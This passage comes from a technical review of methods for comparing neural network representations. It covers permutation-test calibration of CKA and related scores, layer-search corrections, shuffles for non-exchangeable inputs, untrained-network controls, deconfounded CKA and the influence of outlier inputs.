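The p-value doesn't measure the size of the similarity, so Gröger and colleagues also rescale the score itself. They sort the K shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value at position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold τ, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. A real score above it has at most ten scores at or above its own level, including itself, so p is at most 10/201, just under 0.05. The calibrated score is then

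$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\;0\right)$$

where s_obs is the real score and s_max is the highest value the score can take, usually 1.

Suppose two pairs of layers both have a raw CKA of 0.50. The first pair has wide layers and few inputs, so its threshold is 0.45 and its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.09. The second pair has a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.44. For mKNN with k = 10 on 1,024 inputs, the threshold is only slightly above 0.01, so calibration hardly changes the score.

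Subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − τ also undoes the inflation of CKA between related layers. Measured CKA is approximately c + (1 − c)r², where c is the chance level and r² is the true value, so when the threshold τ is close to c, calibration approximately recovers r². In the earlier example with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, where τ is about 0.80, calibration turns the measured 0.85 back into about 0.25.

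The calibrated score depends on α, since a stricter α raises τ and lowers the score. It also can't fall below zero, so its average over many unrelated pairs is slightly positive. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the real score minus the mean of the shuffled scores. This excess doesn't depend on α, and averaging it over many pairs gives the same result as computing it from the averaged scores. Gröger and colleagues also tested the excess and found that it removes the chance level as reliably as the calibrated score does. They advise against dividing it by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, because this distorted the results when the shuffled scores were skewed, as they are for CKA in wide layers.

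### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually score every pair of layers and report the highest value. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the best score will be high by chance even if the layers in every pair are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues prove that if the chance scores have mean μ and their upper tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with spread σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 144 pairs (two 12-layer models) lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 16,384 pairs (two 128-layer models) about 4. If single pairs average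 0.50 by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the maximum averages about 0.53 for 144 pairs and 0.54 for 16,384. Taking the maximum therefore raises the chance score only a little when the chance scores are tightly clustered, and much more when there are few inputs and the chance scores vary widely.

The cure is to put the search inside the shuffle. For each of the K shuffles one draws a single ordering of the inputs, applies it to every layer of the second model, scores all M pairs and keeps only the highest score:

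$$T^{(k)}=\max_{\ell,\ell'}\;s\!\left(X_\ell,\;\pi_k(Y_{\ell'})\right)$$

Here π_k is the k-th ordering. Comparing the real maximum with these K shuffled maxima gives the p-value and threshold. This procedure, known in statistics as maxT, goes back to Westfall and Young (1993). It works equally well for other summaries, such as the mean of the five best pairs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) applies it to a score based on the shortest tree of links that connects all the inputs.

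All layers must receive the same ordering because neighbouring layers resemble each other and their chance scores rise and fall together. If each layer had its own ordering, the chance scores would vary more independently than they do in the real comparison. Their maximum would then be too high, and the test would miss real similarity.

Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best result does not work. Each unrelated pair has up to a 5% chance of a positive calibrated score. Two models with two layers each give four pairs, and if these are independent, the probability that at least one is positive is about 19%. With 144 independent pairs it is over 99.9%. Correlations between layers reduce these figures but don't bring them down to 5%. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this on models made of pure noise, with eight times as many units as inputs and between 2 and 128 layers. The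 maximum CKA rose with the number of layers, both for raw scores and for separately calibrated ones. Calibrating the maximum itself gave a stable result at every depth.

The maxT procedure controls false positives, but it can hide real similarity when chance levels differ between layer pairs. Suppose one pair has a chance level of 0.10 and a real CKA of 0.40, while another has a chance level of 0.45 and a real CKA of 0.46. Tested alone, the first pair would have a calibrated score of about 0.33. When the search covers both pairs, the second determines the real maximum and nearly all the shuffled maxima, so the calibrated maximum is close to zero.

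In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise the calibration of Gröger and colleagues on these grounds. They show that the chance level of the maximum grows with the effective dimension of the layers. In one family of language models, CKA rose with model size before calibration but fell with model size after it, and they predicted this drop from each model's features separately. A study can avoid the problem by fixing the layers in advance. It can also use a score whose average chance level is the same for every pair, such as debiased CKA or mKNN.

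### Tests on synthetic data

Gröger and colleagues tested for false positives on pairs of independent noise tables. Sample sizes ranged from 128 to 4,096 and widths from 128 to 2,048, both doubling at each step. Some of the noise was normally distributed, and some came from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common. They used 200 shuffles and α = 0.05. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to sample size, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5% throughout. The ranking argument already guarantees this limit for independent rows, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation is correct.

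Gröger and colleagues checked whether the test detects real similarity by adding a shared signal, confined to a few directions, to both tables and varying its strength. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew. At high noise levels, where no detectable signal remained, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in one direction. A calibrated score of zero can therefore also mean that a real similarity is too weak to detect with the available inputs.

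On 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA at all widths, both with and without a shared signal. This agreement is useful because the two corrections work differently. Debiased CKA removes the diagonal terms by algebra, while calibrated CKA measures the chance level by shuffling. Shuffling also works for scores such as SVCCA and Procrustes, which have no such algebraic correction in common use. In trained image models from two families, compared on the same 1,024 images, the threshold for CKA rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). The synthetic results therefore also hold for real activations, at least within a family of similar models.

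### Shuffled brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues compared networks with human brain recordings under three conditions: the original pairing of images and responses, a shuffled pairing, and random numbers in place of the recordings. The recordings came from THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. They consisted of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, from three people who viewed 720 kinds of object, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, from three people who viewed 1,854 kinds. The networks were the image classifier ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a classifier with stages modelled on the visual system, and they received one image of each kind.

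With random numbers, ordinary CKA was high for both networks. With real fMRI responses from the primary visual cortex (V1), it rose over the layers of both networks but was only slightly higher for the original pairing than for the shuffled one. With MEG, the two pairings gave equal values. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data. For the original pairing, it was small but positive with fMRI and about zero with MEG. Ordinary CKA alone would have suggested alignment in every case, including with MEG.

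The difference between the original and shuffled scores was informative even for ordinary CKA. In the early visual regions, ordinary CKA exceeded its shuffled baseline by about as much as the debiased CKA score. In the left PPA, a region that responds to scenes, debiased CKA showed no alignment, and ordinary CKA was nearly the same for the original and shuffled pairings. Murphy and colleagues then increased the share of shuffled images from none to all. The scores for V1 and the early layers of ResNet18 fell gradually, while the scores for the left PPA didn't change.

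Murphy and colleagues were puzzled that shuffled recordings behaved differently from random numbers with the same mean and spread at each measurement point. They suggested that ordinary CKA also detects a general pattern typical of brain responses. The chance-level formula offers a simpler explanation that requires no specifically neural pattern. The average CKA over all shuffles depends only on the number of inputs and the participation ratios, which measure how many directions carry the variance. Shuffling the images leaves these ratios unchanged, but independent random numbers lack the correlations between measurement points, so their variance is spread over more directions and the chance level is higher.

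This experiment shows how high the baseline is, but it wasn't a significance test. Murphy and colleagues averaged five shuffles per participant, and with five shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. The lack of alignment in MEG is also only weak evidence that the networks and brains are unrelated, because Murphy and colleagues tried only one way of preprocessing the signals and think a cleaner signal might reveal some alignment.

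### Inputs that are not interchangeable

The p-value is justified only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that re-pairing the rows of two unrelated representations does not change the joint distribution of the data. Independently chosen photographs satisfy this condition, but video frames, words in a document and groups of near-identical pictures do not, because a free shuffle breaks up structure that would be there even if the two networks were unrelated. The shuffled scores then come out too low, and the test rejects too often. For such inputs, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which reorder whole groups or reorder inputs only within their groups.

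In the first example, with four pictures, p was 1/3 when we allowed all 24 orderings. It rises to 1 if we allow only orderings that keep animals paired with animals and vehicles with vehicles, because all four of these (swap cat and dog, swap car and truck, both, or neither) give the real CKA of 0.89. Networks A and B agree only about which pictures are animals, so they show no agreement beyond the division that the shuffle preserves.

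The same issue arises with tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A test might use 1,024 tokens from eight documents of 128 tokens each, with one row per token. Two models may both place tokens from the same document close together. Shuffling the tokens freely destroys this grouping, so almost any such pair of models would score far above the shuffled baseline, even though the data contain only eight independent documents.

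Shuffling whole documents preserves the grouping and each token's position within its document, so a real score that exceeds the shuffled scores has to reflect agreement about particular documents. However, it allows fewer orderings. Eight documents have 40,320, but four have only 24, so with four documents p can't go below about 0.04. The documents must also have equal length or be cut to the same length first. Reordering tokens only within each document tests whether the models agree about individual tokens beyond knowing which document they come from. If a study averages each text into a single row, as Gröger and colleagues did with image captions, shuffling the rows already shuffles whole texts.

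For time series, the usual solution is a circular shift, which moves the whole series along by some number of steps and wraps the end around to the beginning. Waehner and colleagues used it to compare models of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) from six people watching a television series. EEG changes slowly enough that a time window's nearest neighbours are often the windows just before and after it, so two unrelated models that both preserve this smoothness will share many neighbours. Free shuffling removes the smoothness from one model's representations, while a circular shift keeps it in both and changes only which moments are paired.

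Their comparisons between EEG models used 1,080 windows of ten seconds. They tried all 1,079 shifts, so the p-value involved no random sampling and could be as low as 1/1,080. They applied the same shift to all layers and took the maximum over layer pairs for each shift. All 78 comparisons between EEG models of different families exceeded the shifted baseline at p < 0.05 by mKNN, and 75 did by CKA.

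They also compared one family of EEG models with DINOv2, an image model. The raw mKNN rose with the size of the EEG model, but the shifted baseline rose at a similar rate, and the excess over the baseline did not grow consistently. Zhang and colleagues also used circular shifts to test whether individual features of multimodal language models follow fMRI responses, and reported p = 1/12,045.

Circular shifts assume that the series behaves in roughly the same way throughout. A recording with a steady drift violates this assumption because its end doesn't match its beginning. Shifts of only one or two steps also leave the two series almost aligned, so some real agreement enters the baseline, which makes the test slightly too strict.

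| What one reorders | What stays intact | What a real score above the baseline reflects |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs freely | The set of rows in each table | Any relation between the two tables |
| Whole documents or videos | Structure and position within each | Agreement about particular documents or videos |
| Inputs within their class or document | Which group each input belongs to | Agreement within groups |
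| A time series, by circular shift | The order and smoothness of the series | Agreement about particular moments |

### What a rejection shows

If the test with free shuffling rejects the null, the two representations are not independent on these inputs, so one network's row for an input carries some information about the other network's row for the same input. Rejection alone doesn't show that the similarity is large, that training produced it, or that it would appear with other inputs. Gröger and colleagues found significant similarity in all 204 pairs of vision and language models they tested, by both global and local scores, including pairs whose calibrated CKA was small.

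Two networks can be related simply because they receive the same inputs, so even untrained networks can pass the test. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero when they passed the same random numbers through two independent random networks, but this result depends on the inputs. For random linear maps from p independent input dimensions to d units, the averaging argument used for the chance levels gives a true CKA of about d/(d + p + 1). This is near zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have units. When p = d, it is about 0.5, and with enough inputs the test would rightly reject the null hypothesis.

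Rejecting the null also doesn't establish a particular correspondence between the two models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted linear maps from the activations of one language model layer to those of another. It accepted a map if the map reconstructed held-out activations with an R² above 0.5 or if linear CKA between the layers exceeded 0.5. Randomly rotating the map lowered R² to about −0.96 but left CKA unchanged, because CKA does not use the map. A permutation p-value for CKA would not change either. The acceptance rule passed 12 of 20 deliberately wrong or empty candidates.

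They then tested each map by changing the first model's activations, using the map to carry the change over to the second model, and comparing the effects on the two models' outputs. This intervention test rejected every wrong candidate and accepted the genuine map in all four configurations.

Shuffling the pairing also differs from scrambling the inputs, for example by putting the words of each sentence in random order. Scrambling changes both networks' activations but still pairs each sentence with itself, so it tests how much of the similarity depends on word order. Two models may remain very similar on scrambled sentences because both still receive the same words, and the permutation test would then reject its null hypothesis there too. A claim that two models share an understanding of grammar therefore needs the scrambled-input control, since shuffling the pairing removes the shared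 words along with the shared grammar.

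## Untrained and randomised networks as controls

The usual control for the claim that training made two networks alike is a pair of networks of the same design that are untrained or have scrambled weights. Such pairs often score high on similarity measures, and sometimes higher than trained pairs.

### Similarity passed on from the inputs

Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels. A layer with random weights computes weighted sums of those pixels, so it gives the two photographs similar activations and gives a photograph of a dark street very different ones. Another layer with different random weights does the same. CKA compares these patterns of similarity between images, so it is high for the two layers although neither has learned anything.

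The size of the effect depends on the inputs. The earlier formula for random linear maps assumed independent input dimensions. When the dimensions are correlated, their participation ratio γ takes the place of their number, and two random linear layers of d units have a true CKA of

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{d}{d+\gamma+1}$$

A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent noise, two random layers of 512 units would have a CKA of about 0.14. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, and a few directions, such as overall brightness, carry much of the variance. If the effective dimension γ is 10, the same two layers have a CKA of about 0.98. RSA and mKNN scores also rise, because a random linear map into many units roughly preserves the distances between inputs.

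Theory gives a similar result for very wide nonlinear networks. As randomly initialised layers widen, the table of similarities between inputs converges to one that depends only on the inputs and the network's design. Two wide untrained networks of the same design should therefore have closely matching tables, even in their deep layers.

Training gradually replaces this inherited structure. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as modifying the similarities among its inputs layer by layer, moving items with the same label together and items with different labels apart. The early layers of a trained network have changed the least. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports a CKA of nearly 1 between the first layers of trained and untrained image networks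 when training had fitted the data perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues found a corresponding value slightly above 0.8 in a ten-layer network.

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless concluded that similar representations require training. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and found that the early layers of the two groups resembled each other much more than they resembled those of untrained networks. The findings are compatible, since a score can be far above chance and still well below the score of two trained networks. But comparing a trained network with an untrained one only measures how far training has moved one network. The null for the claim that training made two networks alike is the score between two untrained networks, which can be much higher than the score between a trained and an untrained one.

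### Why an untrained pair passes the permutation test

Comparing the two random layers of 512 units on 1,024 photographs with γ = 10 gives a CKA of about 0.98 for the real pairing and an average of about 0.01 for the shuffled pairings. The p-value is at its minimum of 1/(K + 1), and the calibrated score is close to 1.

A shuffle test can correctly detect similarity between two untrained networks that receive the same image. Both representations are functions of that image, so they are independent only if they keep unrelated information about it. Shuffling breaks the pairing of inputs without changing the networks. Randomising the weights removes what the networks learned but keeps the inputs paired.

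*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) illustrates the difference between these two controls. It used translated sentences to compare language models that had each learned a single language, and took the difference between matched and shuffled CKA over 36 language pairs to isolate the sentences' shared meaning. The shuffle preserves each model's design and the statistics of its corpus. However, a sentence and its translation also tend to share length, numerals and some punctuation, and the shuffle destroys those matches along with the match in meaning. Untrained copies of the same models would show how much of the difference these surface properties can produce.

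### Two corrupted ResNets

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They made two random networks by adding separate draws of N(0, 1) noise to all its parameters, which swamps the trained weights because these are usually far smaller than 1. They also compared the original with a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. On 20 random CIFAR-10 test images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original and its fine-tuned copy. One would expect the reverse, since the two trained networks should share low-level features such as edge detectors.

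Cui and colleagues used only 20 images and the ordinary, biased CKA formula, so some of the 0.99 could be chance. For chance alone to give 0.99, the variance of both layers would have to be spread almost evenly over all 19 available directions, which is implausible for photographs. If each layer instead has six effective dimensions, the chance level is about 0.32, and correcting the scores with the approximate formula for inflated CKA lowers 0.99 to about 0.985 and 0.95 to about 0.93. In that case, small-sample bias would have raised both scores without reversing their order. A difference of 0.04 between two single pairs on one draw of 20 images is still weak evidence for the ordering, and the larger test described below is better.

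### Regressing out the input similarity

The correction that Cui and colleagues propose treats the similarity among the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without a direct link between them. Let K be a layer's table of dot products between inputs and K⁰ the same table computed from the raw pixels. They assume that K is a multiple of K⁰ plus a remainder, and they subtract the multiple that fits best:

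$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

Deconfounded CKA (dCKA) subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the pixel dot products from each layer's dot products, separately for each network. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which no table of dot products can have, so dCKA sets them to zero before computing CKA from the two remainders. Deconfounded RSA (dRSA) subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the pixel distances from each layer's Euclidean distances and correlates the ranks of what remains. Both scores keep the invariances of the originals, including invariance to rotation.

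Before the correction, networks A and B have a CKA of 0.89 on the four pictures. Suppose the only contrast in the raw pixels is between animals and vehicles, perhaps because the animals stand on grass and the vehicles on asphalt. The regression then removes this contrast entirely from both networks. This leaves only the difference between cat and dog in A and only the difference between car and truck in B, so dCKA is exactly 0.

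On the 20 CIFAR-10 images, dCKA was 0.43 for the two random ResNets and 0.72 for the two trained ones, which restores the expected order. But 0.43 is hard to interpret. The linear regression on pixels removes some of the strongest directions, which probably spreads the remaining variance more evenly and raises the chance level. If the remainders had about eight effective dimensions, 0.43 would be the average score under shuffling. The score could also reflect real similarity that the regression doesn't capture.

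### Detecting trained pairs, block by block

Cui and colleagues then tested whether each score distinguishes trained pairs from random ones. For the null, they scored 50 pairs of random ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, separately for each of the eight blocks (groups of two or three layers). For the alternative, they compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They counted a trained pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper bound of the null's 95% interval.

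An earlier preprint by Cui and colleagues gives the results for every block and for two kinds of random network. One adds noise from N(0, 10) to each weight of the ImageNet network, and the other permutes the network's weights within each layer. Each cell below shows the share of trained pairs detected against the noise null, then against the permutation null.

| Block | CKA | dCKA | RSA | dRSA |
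|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0.28 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3 | 0, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.08 |
| 4 | 0, 0.28 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.04 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.02 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.24, 0.41 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.26 |

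The preprint and NeurIPS versions of Cui and colleagues' paper report the same figures for the noise null but describe it differently. The NeurIPS version uses 50 pairs of networks with weights drawn from N(0, 10), whereas the preprint adds noise from that distribution to trained weights and compares every pair among 50 networks. With noise that large, the two procedures produce nearly the same networks.

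The correction clearly helps in the early blocks. In blocks 3 and 4, dCKA detects every trained pair, while ordinary CKA detects none against the noise null. Small-sample bias might explain part of the 0.99, but it can't explain CKA's failure here, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. From block 5 onwards, every score fails. The average detection rate of 0.50 for dCKA comes from detecting every pair in half of the network and none in the other half.

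Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks learn different high-level representations because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of image. That would explain why the trained pairs scored low, but not why the random pairs scored high. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below both null distributions, with or without the correction. The likely reason is that untrained networks of the same design have similar representations at every depth, whereas each trained network has replaced the inherited structure with one based on its own classes. Regressing out the raw pixels may do little to change this, because these layers depend on the pixels in a strongly nonlinear way.

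They also tried regressing out the previous layer's similarity table instead of the pixels. For CKA, average detection fell slightly against the noise null, from 0.50 to 0.45, and rose against the permutation null, from 0.51 to 0.62. For RSA, it rose against both, to 0.38 and 0.45 respectively. Detection in the last two blocks stayed below 20%. Regressing out the previous layer also removes the similarity that networks had built up by that layer, so any agreement up to that point would not count.

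### Generalising, memorising and random networks

A high CKA in early layers might still be good evidence if it meant that the two layers were equally useful. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* by comparing three nine-layer networks of the same design. One learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, a second learned the same images with random labels, so it could only memorise them, and a third stayed untrained.

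Over five random seeds, the early layers of the generalising network had a high CKA with those of both other networks. Shared starting weights do not explain this, because it held whether the networks started from the same seed or from different ones. Small-sample bias does not explain it either, because Davari and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of HSIC.

The filters (the small patterns of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image) looked nothing alike in the three networks. Davari and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers, on the first and second layers of each network, and the probes' accuracies on test images differed too. So a high CKA doesn't show that two layers have similar filters, or that their features are equally useful for the task.

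CKA measures the geometry correctly here, but it would be a mistake to read its value as a measure of learned features. Many different sets of filters preserve the broad arrangement of the images, and CKA compares only that arrangement.

A different score can separate generalising networks from memorising ones. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio used a version of CCA that weights each correlation by how much of the layer it accounts for. They found that networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than networks trained on random labels were. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not reveal the difference. Morcos and colleagues compared networks within each group, whereas Davari and colleagues compared them across the groups. The memorising networks are a useful control in both studies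 because they go through the same training procedure on the same images, so any difference from the generalising networks must come from the link between images and labels.

### Untrained language models

Recent comparisons of language models with untrained copies disagree even about the direction of the difference.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models on 800 problems. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the random models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap has no width-related bias, so that bias in CKA cannot fully explain why the random models were more similar. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the convergence comes from the architecture and that the learned part is smaller than raw CKA suggests.

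That conclusion assumes that the untrained score can be subtracted from the trained one, which here would give a negative amount of learned convergence. Training evidently replaced one kind of shared structure with another, so the difference between the scores can't show how much of the trained models' shared structure was learned. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of architecture and inputs, since the untrained models read the same problems. Feeding them random token sequences, or comparing untrained models of quite different designs, would help.

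*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared trained and untrained versions of Qwen2, which predicts the next word, and FLAN-T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. At the middle layers, both CKA and the Procrustes comparison rated the untrained versions as more aligned than the trained ones. Tests of whether related texts cluster together within a model gave the opposite result, with none of 20 significant for the untrained models. Clustering therefore required learned weights, although general alignment did not. The clustering signal was weaker for paraphrase pairs, which did not cluster significantly at the middle layers of three trained models.

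*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that training raises similarity. It compared seven models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, using CKA corrected for estimation bias. Pairs of pretrained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. After random reinitialisation of all parameters, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average was 0.46. The bias correction may partly explain the disagreement with the other two studies, but the models, texts and choice of layers also differ, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

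Even after the bias correction, the untrained models in that study scored far from zero, as one would expect if they preserve the similarity between the questions. The study tested whether one model derives from another, and the right baseline for that claim is the score between models that different developers trained independently, rather than the score between untrained networks. The existing method REEF treats models with a CKA below 0.5 as unrelated, yet every pretrained pair scored above 0.5 even though neither model was derived from the other.

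Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, show a third pattern, in which the score barely changes with training. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024), CKA was 0.92 for both untrained and partly pretrained networks and 0.96 for fully pretrained ones. A dissimilarity score that compares how activity evolves over time did separate the groups. Relative to the fully pretrained networks, it was 0.341 for the partly pretrained networks and 0.600 for the untrained ones.

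### Ways to randomise a network

Researchers use several kinds of randomised network, and these do not remove the same things.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting weights | The network's design | Everything that training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Weights permuted within each layer | The design and the exact set of weight values in each layer | The arrangement of those values into filters |
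| Noise added to trained weights | The design and, if the noise is small, most of what the network learned | More as the noise grows |
| Training on random labels | The design, the training procedure and the images | The link between images and labels |

Freshly initialized networks are a suitable control for the claim that training made two networks alike, because training starts from such networks. Their weights should come from the same distribution as the initial weights in the real training run. The detection test's weights, drawn from N(0, 10), are far larger than ordinary initial weights, so its networks do not correspond to any stage of normal training.

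Permuted networks are useful controls when the sizes of the weights might explain a high similarity score. Permuting a trained network's weights preserves their sizes, including the few large weights that training often produces. If trained pairs score higher than freshly initialised networks but not higher than permuted ones, the sizes of the weights may explain the gain. In the table of detection rates, ordinary CKA in block 3 detected all trained pairs against permuted networks and none against noisy ones, so a study that reports only one null can give a misleading impression of its score.

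Cui and colleagues made six copies of the ImageNet network with small, increasing amounts of noise and compared them with the original across 19 kinds of image corruption. A copy scored significantly closer to the original than the next, noisier copy did in 18% of cases for CKA, 29% for dCKA, 16% for RSA and 23% for dRSA.

Whichever control a study uses, it needs many random networks, because a single pair gives only one draw from the null distribution and can't show its spread. The study must also give the random networks the same inputs as the trained ones, and use the same layer-selection procedure and estimator for both. To apply this method to individual features, researchers train sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights.

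### Whether to remove the input structure

The correction assumes that similarity inherited from the inputs is spurious. One can object that if two networks both keep the inputs in their original arrangement, they do represent them that way and are alike in that respect. In the four-picture example, even if A and B had been successfully trained to separate animals from vehicles, dCKA would still be 0 because the pixels happened to contain the same contrast. The regression compares only two tables of similarities, so it cannot show whether a network inherited a contrast or learned to keep it.

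Everything two networks have in common on a set of inputs comes through those inputs, so removing the inputs' influence entirely would leave no similarity to measure. Kornblith and colleagues note that when two representations are deterministic functions of the same input, they cannot share more information than either contains about that input. A correction can therefore remove only the influence of one description of the inputs, and dCKA removes the part that is linear in pixel similarity. Text has no obvious equivalent of pixels. One could use shared words or the model's own embedding layer, and each choice would remove something different.

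Cui and colleagues expect CKA and dCKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the inputs come from one dataset, for example when comparing networks trained from different starting weights. The correction matters most when a study compares scores across datasets, because each dataset has its own similarity structure. They took a language model trained on 100 languages and trained it further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian to see whether it changed more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and the similarity of the two models was −0.23 for CKA and 0.72 for dCKA. For images in four visual styles, the correlation was 0.68 for CKA and 0.75 for dCKA. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the preprint had reported larger values for dCKA (0.92 for languages and 0.90 for images) and each correlation is based on only four domains. The correction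 made almost no difference to predicting which networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images (0.139 against 0.145).

Regressing out the similarity among inputs is unsuitable for some neuroscience applications, where that similarity can be worth keeping. If the claim is that a network's early layers and the early visual cortex both preserve the layout of an image, regressing out pixel similarity would remove the finding itself. An untrained network is still a useful control in that case, since it shows how close a network of the same design comes to the brain recordings before training.

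## Outliers and the choice of dataset

The permutation test and the untrained-network control both keep the set of inputs fixed, so neither shows whether a score would be similar on other inputs. The score may change because a few unusual inputs can determine most of a CKA score, and the same two networks can have a high similarity score on one collection of images and a low score on another.

### CKA as a sum over principal components

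The principal components of a centred table are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. For table X, let λᵢ be the sum of squares along the i-th direction, and let uᵢ be the list of the n inputs' positions along it, scaled to unit length. Let μⱼ and wⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use a form of linear CKA that Kornblith and colleagues had derived:

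$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The dot product uᵢ · wⱼ is 1 if two components arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In the example with four pictures, the contrast between animals and vehicles has λ = 16 in network A and μ = 4 in network B, and the two components match perfectly, so this pair contributes 64. Every other pair contributes 0, so the result is again 0.89.

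Because the formula multiplies the two variances, large components count for more than their share. For example, if the first component carries 80% of the variance in both tables and 20 others carry 1% each, CKA is at least 0.997 whenever the first components coincide, regardless of how the other 20 align. As the first component's share approaches 100% in both tables, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two first components.

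A component can become that large either because most inputs vary along it, as with animals and vehicles, or because one input lies very far from the others.

### One input in a thousand

Two independent tables of normal random numbers with n = 1,000 inputs, d = 10 units and variance 1 have a CKA of about 0.01, the chance level. Suppose we replace the row for one input in both tables with a row of length 100, which can point in a different direction in each table. The other 999 rows remain unrelated.

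An ordinary row has length √10 ≈ 3.2, so the squared lengths of all the ordinary rows add up to about 10,000. The outlier's squared length is also 10,000, so a single input supplies half of the total variance. The score follows from the components:

1. In each table, the first component points towards the outlier and has λ ≈ 11,000, made up of 10,000 from the outlier and 1,000 from the other rows. The other nine components have λ ≈ 1,000 each.
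2. The first components of the two tables have a cosine of about 0.91, because both consist mostly of the same input's position. The squared cosine is about 0.83.
3. CKA is therefore about 0.83 × 11,000² / (11,000² + 9 × 1,000²) ≈ 0.77.

An outlier of length 50 would raise CKA to about 0.30, and one of length 200 would raise it to about 0.95.

The score of 0.77 would be highly significant in a permutation test. A shuffle pairs the outlier with itself only one time in a thousand, and otherwise the shuffled CKA is around 0.002. With 200 shuffles, the p-value is usually the smallest possible, 1/201, and the calibrated score is also about 0.77. The test is correct, since the same input is extreme in both tables. But a reader might take 0.77 to mean that the two networks arrange all thousand inputs alike, which is false for the other 999.

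The other scores react differently. The last row of the table below shows the scores after replacing ten data rows instead of one, with all ten pointing in the same direction within each data table.

| Shared outliers of length 100 | CKA | Debiased CKA | RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | mKNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ten, in one direction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

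With a single outlier, debiased CKA is 0, give or take about 0.02, because the outlier's contribution to the numerator lies on the diagonal, which the debiased estimator drops. Ten outliers in one direction also have large dot products with each other in both tables, and debiasing doesn't remove these because they lie off the diagonal. RSA barely changes because an outlier's distances can only take the top ranks, however far away it lies. mKNN changes only for the outliers themselves.

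### Blocks of similar layers in large networks

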